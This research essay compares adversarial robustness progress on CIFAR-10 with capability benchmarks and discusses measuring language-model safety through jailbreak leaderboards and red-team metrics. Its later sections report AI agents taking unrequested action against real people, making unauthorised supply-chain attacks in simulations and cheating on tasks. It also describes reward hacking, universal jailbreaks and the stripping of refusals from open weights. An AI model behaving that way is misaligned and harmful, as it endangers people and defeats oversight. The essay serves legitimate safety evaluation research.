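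Agents that improve robust training are much harder to find. No published work seems to have used them to raise CIFAR-10 scores, although the tools exist. *ARMOR++* cites an earlier system, AgentHPO, in which a language model tunes settings based on previous results. Tuning matters a great deal in robust training, as Debenedetti and colleagues' failed replication showed. Attackers will probably benefit from agents first, because an agent can test an attack on a finished model fairly quickly, while each attempt at a better large model can take days or weeks of training.

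### Why the line is flat

The flat line has three common explanations: further gains became too hard, researchers moved to language models, or people stopped submitting results. All three can be true, and they fit different periods.

The best explanation for the slowdown before 2023 is that improvements became harder to find. The top score rose by about 22 points between June 2017 and October 2020, or 6.5 points a year, and then by another 8 points up to mid-2024, or roughly 2 a year. In his talk, Carlini calls this later period a plateau. That is a little harsh, but the comparison with 2020 is fair, because extending the trend at that time suggested a score of about 90% by 2024. A lack of entries cannot explain the slowdown, since RobustBench lists 40 models from 2021 and 2022, and the record rose by only 0.7 points in those two years. The test had not changed either. Carlini suggests that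 the original problem, in which the attacker has full access to the model, may have been too hard.

The leaderboard has no entries after 2024, and the difficulty of setting a record does not explain why. Nearly nine in ten of the listed models never held the record, but their developers still submitted them. If developers had kept trying and failing to set a record, there should be new entries lower on the leaderboard.

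Paper counts show that the wider field has not shrunk. Carlini (2018) kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, which had over 1,000 entries when that page was last updated in November 2019. The 2024 talk gives a total of over 9,000. The list stopped in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced a continuation. By 1 September 2026, Waseda University had added 2,806 more, or about 240 a month, compared with an average of about 180 a month between late 2019 and 2025. The increase may not be real, because Waseda selects papers with a classifier and accepts any rated at least 40% likely to belong, but a collapse would still be visible.

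The subject of the research has changed. Waseda's list for August 2026 has 226 papers, ordered by the classifier's confidence. Judging by the titles of the first 145 or so, about two in five concern language models, vision-language models or agents built on them. The share is probably higher further down the list, since the classifier was trained on an older list and assigns higher confidence to papers that resemble it. Only four of these titles mention adversarial training, and one of those papers is about linear models. The rest of the image work is largely about attacks on particular systems, such as traffic-sign readers, face recognition and robots.

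*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes the same move and notes that researchers at first treated attacks on language models like attacks on images. Some of RobustBench's founders also made this move. Maksym Andriushchenko worked on *Claudini*, and Edoardo Debenedetti led the work on AgentDojo, which tests attacks on language-model agents.

That leaves the third reading. Submissions clearly stopped, since A3 and its rivals have AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 but are not listed. It is much less likely that a better model exists but was never submitted. No published claim above 73.71% seems to have held up under the same rules, and the new methods have mostly been tried on networks that could not compete for the record. Beating it with known methods would take more than the 10²¹ operations spent in 2024, for a gain of a few points on a test that many of the people best placed to try no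 longer work on.

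## Robust accuracy beside capability scores, 2017 to 2026

Between June 2017 and April 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.04% to 73.71%. Whether that is slow depends on the unit of measurement and the comparison.

A rise from 50% to 55% and a rise from 94% to 99% are both five percentage points, but the first removes a tenth of the errors and the second removes five-sixths. Counting errors captures this difference. So does the log-odds of the accuracy p, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, and has no upper or lower limit. If perfect accuracy is impossible, the distance to a ceiling is also informative. The table uses a ceiling of 90.46%, the 2024 estimate of the share of attacked images that people would label correctly.

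| Unit | June 2017 | October 2020 | April 2024 | Yearly change before October 2020 | Yearly change after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 44.04% | 65.87% | 73.71% | +6.5 points | +2.2 points |
| Errors under attack | 55.96% | 34.13% | 26.29% | −14% | −7% |
| Log-odds | −0.24 | 0.66 | 1.03 | +0.27 | +0.11 |
| Gap to 90.46% | 46.4 points | 24.6 points | 16.8 points | −17% | −10% |

Over the whole period, errors fell by slightly more than half, the log-odds rose by 1.27, and the gap to the ceiling shrank by 64%. Progress was 1.7 to 2.9 times slower after October 2020, depending on the measure.

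The size of the slowdown depends on the dividing date, because the record jumped by more than 5 points in October 2020. If we count that jump in the later period, the log-odds rose by 0.19 per year in the earlier period and 0.18 per year in the later one, so the slowdown almost disappears. If we instead divide the record into three periods, at May 2019 and March 2021, the rates are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.11 per year. Progress therefore slowed gradually, without a sharp turning point in 2020.

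At 0.11 a year, the record would reach 90% in about 2035 and 99% in about 2057. It may take longer, because the scaling laws of 2024 predict a further slowdown and nobody has set a record since then.

All these rates exclude the largest single improvement, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. It gained 44 points over an ordinary classifier, which scores zero under attack.

### Capability scores

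The closest comparison is with ordinary image classification, where researchers used similar networks in the same years. Bunzel's VanillaBench lists the best clean accuracy known in each year from 2018 to 2024. On CIFAR-10 it was 99.37% in 2019 and 99.50% from 2020 on. The 2018 figure, 93.57%, is too low, because the same paper gives 96.0% for a network published in 2016. From that network on, the clean error rate halved three times in four years, from 4% to 0.5%, while the error rate under attack took almost seven years to halve once.

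However, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept up reasonably well with clean accuracy on ImageNet, one of the best-known capability scores of its time. The best clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.62% in 2018 to 91.00% in 2022 and then stopped rising. That is a gain of 0.89 in log-odds, compared with 0.93 for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the same four years. The ImageNet gain may have been even smaller if the list also misses better models from 2018. Robustness seems to have improved more slowly if we count errors, which more than halved on ImageNet but fell by 40% under attack on CIFAR-10.

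Robust accuracy did not keep up with language models' recent mathematics scores. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, 48 of them private. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best model that month, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3% and most other leading models scored zero. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

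In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That left 41 private problems. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems (97.6%). By the end of the month, GPT-6.1 Sol had reached 100%, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Score | Start | End | Log-odds gained per year |
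|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 44.04%, June 2017 | 73.71%, April 2024 | 0.19 |
| Clean accuracy, ImageNet | 80.62%, 2018 | 91.00%, 2022 | 0.22 |
| Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 96.0%, 2016 | 99.50%, 2020 | 0.53 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original problems only | 6.3%, July 2025 | 38%, by June 2026 | at least 2.3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, including the revision | 6.3%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | more than 5 |

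The last row overstates the speed because a revision during that period changed or removed 19 of the original 50 problems. Before the revision, a model could have lost the point for correctly solving a faulty problem. The row above is not affected by this change and still shows a rate more than eight times that of robust accuracy in its faster period.

Other changes to the test may have helped too. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text per problem, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions. There is no sign that this access raised the score of GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI could not see.

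### The clean accuracy that robust models lose

Robust models also give up some capability, and papers that introduce them rarely report how much. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of ordinary, or "vanilla", classifiers. Most of the figures for ordinary classifiers come from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. For each dataset, Bunzel compared the robust models with the best ordinary model, the median one and the median of the top ten. Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best ordinary model known when the robust model appeared, and with an ordinary network of the same or a related architecture.

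The table gives the average clean accuracy of the robust models and how many percentage points they fall short of several references.

| Test | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Below the best ordinary model | Below the median ordinary model | Below the same or a related architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
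| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |

The last column is the best estimate of the drop in accuracy caused by adversarial training itself, since the others also reflect differences in architecture. It is still approximate, because 94 of the 184 models Bunzel matched are paired with only a related architecture. WideResNet-70-16, for example, is paired with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The larger network would probably do better with ordinary training, so the true drop for these models may be larger. On CIFAR-100, exact matches alone give a smaller drop, 14.0 points, but there are only ten of them.

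The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. In 2020, the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ test averaged 84.56% clean accuracy, 15 points below the best ordinary model. In 2023 they averaged 93.16%, about 6 points below it, and in 2024 the gap was 8 points. The ten most robust models are 5.9 points below the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10, a smaller gap than the average suggests. On CIFAR-100 the gap is still 21.2 points.

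VanillaBench has several weaknesses as a source. Its CIFAR references are based on only 20 to 22 ordinary models per dataset. Its filter for extra training data does not seem to work, because the best ImageNet model "without extra data" is CoCa, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned images. Some figure captions contradict the tables, which are more reliable. For example, one caption says that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy.

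Bunzel uses the uncorrected 75.28% for MeanSparse instead of the 73.10% on RobustBench. This doesn't affect the clean-accuracy losses, but using the higher figure in the rates above would add 0.08 to the log-odds, equal to about nine months of progress at the later pace.

### How fair the comparison is

FrontierMath is famous partly because models solved it so quickly. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. Anyone who chose this test to represent capability in 2026 would conclude that AI systems had made very little progress.

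The best model also depends on the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score on an index combining many benchmarks, 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but trails 164 to 167 on software engineering alone. FrontierMath is therefore an unusually favourable example of capability progress, and CIFAR-10 may be an unusually unfavourable example of safety progress.

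Better measurement also moves the two kinds of score in opposite directions. A capability score shows what evaluators have managed to get a model to do, so giving the model better tools usually raises it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with the standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that let it keep more of its earlier reasoning. Better attacks lower robust accuracy, and they lowered it by 7 points for the 2021 neural ODE model. Some of the difference between the two curves therefore comes from better evaluation.

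A worst-case score is also stricter. Two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the original Tier 4 show how much the counting rule matters. The model solved six of the 48 problems in each run and eight in at least one, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, so it must have solved four in both.

| Counting rule | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in at least one run | 8 | 17% |
| Average of the two runs | 6 | 13% |
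| Solved in both runs | 4 | 8% |

Robust accuracy uses the strictest of these rules, since an image counts only if the model withstands every attack. Two runs are also far fewer than the thousands of altered images that AutoAttack may try. Capability researchers sometimes use the most generous rule, which counts a problem as solved if any model has solved it at least once. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported in October 2025 that models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems by this rule, while the best single run had solved 29%.

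Strict counting, which credits a model only if every attack on an image fails, explains the low level of robust accuracy better than its slow rise. Suppose an attacker has 100 independent ways to alter an image, and each has a 1% chance of fooling the model. Average accuracy is 99%, but the chance of withstanding all 100 is 0.99^100, or 37%. If better training cuts each attack's chance to 0.1%, the average rises to 99.9% and the chance of withstanding all 100 rises to 90%. In log-odds, the average gains 2.3 and the stricter score gains 2.8, so the stricter score rises at least as fast. Real attacks are neither independent nor limited to 100, but the example suggests that robust accuracy rose slowly because training was slow to reduce the underlying weaknesses.

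Spending on training also differs greatly. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula puts the record CIFAR-10 model at about 1.4 × 10²¹ training operations. Llama 7B, a small language model from 2023, took about 4 × 10²², or 28 times as many, and the leading models of 2026 take far more. But their scaling laws imply that with existing image generators, unlimited computing power would add only about 10 points to robust accuracy. More money would probably have raised the robust accuracy curve somewhat without making it look like FrontierMath's.

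### Which safety scores follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores on a wide range of safety benchmarks simply rise as models become more capable. If they did, a separate record of safety progress would add little information. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

"Safetywashing" (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. It rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation and became each model's capability score. The paper then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, with safety results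 arranged so that higher always meant safer. For image classifiers, it used ordinary ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that classifiers find hard | 0.98 |
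| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Inference questions written to fool older language models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Calibration error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| PGD on ImageNet, 8/255 | Small changes computed for each model | −0.42 |
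| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with capability. Some robustness tests follow this pattern and others don't, depending on how researchers make the examples. ImageNet-A and ANLI are fixed collections of examples that were hard for earlier models, and a more capable model can learn to handle them. PGD searches for new weaknesses in each model it attacks, so general improvement need not help. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard also uses attacks that search each model for weaknesses, which is a good reason to treat it as more than another measure of capability.

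Ren and colleagues discuss a common argument for expecting this result, which is that robustness concerns rare cases while capability concerns typical ones. By analogy, a person who becomes resistant to a poison does not become more intelligent. The opposing argument is that better robustness means better representations, which should improve performance in general. Ren and colleagues consider both arguments too unreliable to settle the question without measurements.

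The −0.42 correlation for PGD mostly reflects a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy within a given network, so it does not show that capable classifiers tend to be less robust. Of the 64 networks listed in the appendix, 52 are versions of four architectures, mostly retrained with different perturbation budgets. Training one network against a larger budget usually makes it more robust and less accurate on clean images, which produces a negative correlation by itself.

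Among the eleven models that have held the CIFAR-10 record since 2017, by contrast, clean and robust accuracy tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The clean error rate fell by about half, from 12.86% to 6.32%, and so did the error rate under attack. But high clean accuracy alone does not make a model robust. The ordinary classifier on RobustBench has higher clean accuracy than any of the eleven and no robustness.

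The jailbreak results are less certain. With only 26 models, a correlation of about −0.3 could easily arise by chance. The jailbreak prompts were also not optimised separately against each model, so they are a weaker test than PGD.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how unstable such correlations can be. Two benchmarks for AI agents had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off between the skills they test, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When random sets of seven were drawn from those 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

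They also compared newer models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour elsewhere. Knowledge scores had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With about 40 models instead of 21, the correlation rose to 0.34 for jailbreaks and −0.16 for blackmail and leaks. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents tend to use dangerous capabilities, likewise found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability.

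A model's developer seems to matter more. After adjusting for knowledge scores, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in the models' rankings on blackmail and leaking, and over half in their jailbreak rankings. The study included only a few models from each developer, and it cannot show which of the developers' choices made the difference.

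## Whether alignment could be measured in the same way

A CIFAR-10 score from 2018 is comparable with one from 2024 because of five features of the test:

- Every model faces the same 10,000 images with the same labels.
- The attacker has a fixed limit of 8 steps on each pixel value.
- A program searches for the worst case, so the result depends little on who runs it.
- Developers hand over the trained weights, so evaluators can attack old models with new tools.
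- Anyone can lower a published score by finding a better attack.

Alignment covers far more than any single test could. But most of the difficulties in measuring it appear even in the narrow requirement, accepted by almost everyone, that a language model should never give instructions for building a bomb. Carlini used this example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk to alignment researchers.

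### A model that never gives dangerous instructions

The requirement has the same mathematical form as robust accuracy. Take n dangerous requests, and write rᵢ for one of them, f for the model and A for the set of prompts an attacker may send. Let J be a judge that returns 1 if a reply supplies what rᵢ asks for, and 0 otherwise. Then:

safe share = (1/n) × the number of requests i for which J(f(p), rᵢ) = 0 for every prompt p in A

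For images, J only has to compare two labels, and A is the set of pictures within the perturbation budget. Nobody has written a formula for J when the attacker wants bomb instructions. Researchers at first searched replies for set phrases, and now usually use another language model to judge whether the attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with these judges. Many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. An attack can fool the judge as well as the model. And a defence with a built-in filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same replies the judge misses.

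A worst-case score magnifies the judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and an attacker tries 1,000 prompts for each request. If the errors are independent, the judge will flag at least one reply for more than 99.9% of the requests, even if the model is perfectly safe. People can check the flagged replies, but Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work.

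One partial remedy is to test only clear cases. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index limited to harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. The index also has to give credit for answering harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. The image test needs no similar safeguard, because a classifier that gives every picture the same label is right only a tenth of the time.

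Another difficulty is deciding how to limit the attacker. Image benchmarks use a perturbation budget, which caps how much an attacker can change a picture, because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker could turn a cat into a dog, the label should change too. Bomb instructions are unacceptable whatever the prompt, so there is no similar reason to keep the prompt close to an original.

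Evaluators can instead limit the attacker's resources, such as the number of attempts, the hours of work or the money spent. But an expert with better tools achieves more with the same hours and money, so an unchanged model would seem to get weaker over time. A limit of eight steps of pixel value avoids this problem because it meant the same in 2018 as in 2026. To compare models fairly under a limit on hours or money, evaluators would have to attack the old models again with the new tools.

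Searching for the worst case is also harder with text. Carlini notes that anyone who can train a classifier can attack it, because both tasks use the same kind of gradient. Text is made of separate units called tokens, so an attacker can't change a word very slightly. There is also no smooth measure of how close a reply is to being dangerous. Researchers give their attack programs a simpler substitute goal, but a model that resists attacks based on the substitute may still fail on the real goal.

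In February 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that the best attacks often came from human experts. That objection weakened in February 2026, when the AI Security Institute, a UK government organisation, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of dangerous requests. An automated search may still miss the worst case, and no automated search for language models has a record of reliability like AutoAttack's.

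Open weights made the image record possible, but they create a problem for language models because an attacker can change the weights as well as read them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that attackers can also disable separate monitoring systems. Nearly every open model would probably fail a test that gave attackers the full access image researchers assume.

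The best-defended models are closed, so outsiders can test them only through the developer's service. The score then describes a whole system, including any filters around the model, and Rando and colleagues note that developers often change these systems without saying so. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and open ones without safety filters. This realistically reflects what an attacker would face, but it means one ranking compares complete systems with bare models.

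Public correction also works differently for language models. When someone finds a better attack, the developer will often fix the weakness, which protects users but means later attacks can't be compared on the same model. Researchers also can't safely publish a working attack in full, so outsiders can't check the result. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers need to give outside researchers effective ways to report what they find.

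### Scores for language models so far

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the closest text equivalent of the image test in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned open language models into classifiers for six questions with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam. The attacker could add only a short string of text, and a program searched for the most damaging one. They measured the attack success rate, the share of examples that a model got right before the attack and wrong after it.

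They first tested whether larger models are more robust without any special training, using Pythia models ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, one model was easier to attack than another, despite being more than 50 times as large. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

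Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. By the same definition, the rate for the record CIFAR-10 model is 21%, because AutoAttack succeeded on 1,997 of the 9,368 images that the model had classified correctly. This comparison doesn't prove that text is easier to defend, because the text tasks have only two possible answers and attacks on text may be further from the true worst case.

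Howe and colleagues also compared how much compute attackers and defenders need. At every model size they studied, attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their compute. The attacker's advantage was smaller for larger models, so defence could come to need less compute than attack if the trend continued. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* likewise found that defence took a smaller share of training compute as models grew.

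This approach works because the models answer yes or no. When Howe and colleagues tested models that write free text, they needed a language model to judge the output. Their main results are still useful in practice because many filters that protect language models are also classifiers. A public record of how robust those filters are would meet more of the five conditions than any score for a complete chatbot.

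Standard jailbreak benchmarks try to score free text. Rando and colleagues cite two from 2024, one by Mazeika and colleagues and one by Chao and colleagues. Francesco Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko and Edoardo Debenedetti, who had helped build RobustBench, worked on the second. The underlying problems remain despite their involvement, because evaluators have to judge how harmful a reply is, and many of the most important models are closed and change over time.

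The AI Security Institute uses a simpler measure, the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

That is much faster progress than anything in the CIFAR-10 record after 2017, but the evidence consists of two unnamed systems. The figure also depends heavily on what the experts try to obtain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes one model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. That 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the improvement over six months. Recent models from different developers took between about 30 minutes and 5 hours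 to break.

Davies, whose team at the institute does this testing, calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says attackers improve whenever defenders do. As of December 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measures robustness in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 with attacks assembled from a fixed collection of parts, mostly adapted from public sources. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological, explosive, and cyber threats. The costs in the table are for random search.

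| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Using the same attacks on all four models makes this a much better comparison than developers' own reports, which usually compare a model only with its predecessor, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The ranking also seems fairly stable, since the same two models were weak against both random and expert-guided attacks. The absolute numbers are less stable. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones.

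Timm and colleagues also tested some earlier versions, which is a small start on a record over time. Experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological threats in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found at least as many in the newer model as in the older one. They found none in any area in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors, so the test cannot show whether those successors are more robust.

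A harder test could separate those models, but the current one leaves out attacks that adapt to their target, the kind that broke so many image defences. AI Frontiers reports a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a perfect record on this test, to help with cyberattacks. A good score, like high robust accuracy, means only that the attacks tried so far have failed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that the result "is not a certificate of safety".

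A model that is cheaper to query may also look less robust in dollar terms for that reason alone. Dividing the total cost by the number of attempts suggests that each random attack cost roughly $4 on Grok 4.5 and $5 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although this is only approximate because the published estimates also correct for attacks that duplicate one another. FAR.AI plans to revise its method as attacks and defences change, which will keep the test relevant but could make new results incomparable with earlier ones unless it retests the old models.

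The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, has the widest coverage, with scores for 54 models on chemical and biological misuse. It reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical misuse, Gray Swan's November 2026 reports put this chance at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These are average scores, and real attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would break the first model 95% of the time and the second 51%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figures could be very different, but a low score for one attempt does not show that a model is safe against a persistent attacker. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

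A shared severity scale would make some of these results easier to compare. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed one modelled on the standard ratings for software vulnerabilities. The proposed scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

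Preserving old systems, as RobustBench does with image classifiers, would probably be the most useful step. If developers stored each retired version with its filters and let an outside evaluator attack it, the evaluator could compare old and new language models on the same scale without publishing dangerous details.

### How far the lessons of image robustness apply

In a talk, Carlini presents the plateau in image robustness as a warning, because alignment researchers are working on a less precisely defined problem and perhaps have less time. Carlini expects them to publish many defences that nobody can properly check.

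The resulting advice is to avoid problems that contain the whole adversarial example problem. The requirement that a model never give bomb instructions, whatever the input, probably contains it. If the model accepts pictures, for instance, it would have to withstand every small change to a picture as well as every possible text. A requirement that covers only some users, inputs or kinds of access might not contain the whole problem. Carlini says there are many ways to choose a problem that doesn't, but gives no examples.

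The warning applies most strongly to goals that allow no failures, and less to goals that only require attacks to be difficult. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that developers who control access and concentrate on one kind of misuse can make faster progress than the image record would imply.

Rando and colleagues argue that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They note that proofs of robustness for images depend on a limit on what the attacker can do, and there is no agreed limit for language models. Defenders instead train on known attacks or add filters, and cannot calculate how much safety these provide. A jailbreak score therefore has no proven lower bound comparable to certified accuracy.

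*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, the version for ICML 2026, states a stronger conclusion than the earlier version. The earlier version says that although newer models may be harder to attack on average, worst-case security has barely improved.

Whether that is right depends partly on the unit of measurement. The institute's results as of December 2025 show no progress in whether experts can break a system at all, because they broke every one, but they do show a 40-fold increase in the work it takes. Robust accuracy is also a graded measure, and even the best CIFAR-10 classifier would fail a test that required it to withstand attacks on every image.

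Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work focus on small, formally defined problems. One possible example they mention is jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length. They also report the opposing view that such limits are artificial and that researchers are right to tackle real attackers directly. Both kinds of work seem necessary, but only work on formally defined problems is likely to produce scores that remain comparable for a decade.

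Another response is to design alignment methods that do not need robust models. By 2023, some alignment researchers expected robustness to keep lagging behind capability. They worried less about outside attackers than about AI systems that train or check other AI systems. In one common method, a reward model learns from people's judgements and then scores a second model's answers during training. Training pushes the second model toward high-scoring answers, including those that score well only because the reward model is wrong. In effect, it searches for the reward model's errors, much as PGD searches for adversarial examples.

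These researchers therefore want alignment methods to tolerate faults. They suggest using several independent checks, limiting what each system can learn about the others, and training less intensively against any one score. Critics reply that continued human feedback will expose the reward model's mistakes, so a fragile reward model mainly means collecting more feedback. Who is right depends on how much more feedback is needed. The method may be practical if one correction fixes a whole class of mistakes, but people could never keep up if each correction fixes only one.

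There is fairly good evidence that capability alone does not bring robustness. In a public attack competition, the AI Security Institute found that scores on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. "Safetywashing" also found no tendency for more capable models to resist jailbreaks better. But the institute attributes the improvement in some safeguards to developers' effort, so robustness may lag behind capability partly because most developers have put little effort into it.

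After Carlini's talk, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI raised a more hopeful argument, that text has fewer dimensions than images. Carlini agreed that this might make defence much easier, since an image can contain a million continuously varying numbers, while a prompt may contain about a thousand words from a fixed vocabulary. But the number of possible prompts with 1,000 tokens and 100,000 options for each still has about 5,000 digits, compared with nearly 3,800 digits for the number of altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image. Carlini's main reservation was that even if someone solved the problem, nobody would know how to confirm it.

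Deployed systems also have defences that the image test does not allow. A company can monitor conversations, ban users who attack its model, and limit access to dangerous capabilities. A real attacker therefore gets fewer attempts than someone running PGD on the image test, and may get caught. The institute credits these defences, along with better training, for much of the recent progress. Rando and colleagues accept that such defences protect users, but warn that complicated, secret ones prevent rigorous testing. Monitoring also cannot protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

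Raff and colleagues argue that many applications do not need robust models. Their argument is most convincing where mistakes do little harm and nobody gains by causing them, and least convincing for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since a single successful attack could do great harm.

### What a worst-case score would miss

Such a score could show how a system behaves under a stated attacker with a stated amount of effort. Carlini argues that a model is unlikely to deceive its users by chance if someone deliberately trying to make it do so cannot succeed. The argument depends on the attacker's search covering the situations that matter and on evaluators recognising deception. Recognising deception is harder than checking an answer for bomb instructions, because evaluators would need to know what the model treats as true.

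Jailbreak scores don't measure harmful actions that nobody asked for. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. No one had jailbroken the agents into doing this. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that they had internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker.

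In September, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A model could get better at refusing dangerous requests while its behaviour as an agent got worse. Gray Swan therefore reports separately how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs. This figure is an average over 25 scenarios and does not come from a search for the worst case.

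Good behaviour is also weak evidence of a model's aims. Suppose a model writes bomb instructions and a separate filter blocks them. The complete system passes the test, just as it would if the model had refused. The two cases may be equally good for preventing misuse, but they are very different for alignment, because the first model could cause harm wherever the filter is missing or fails.

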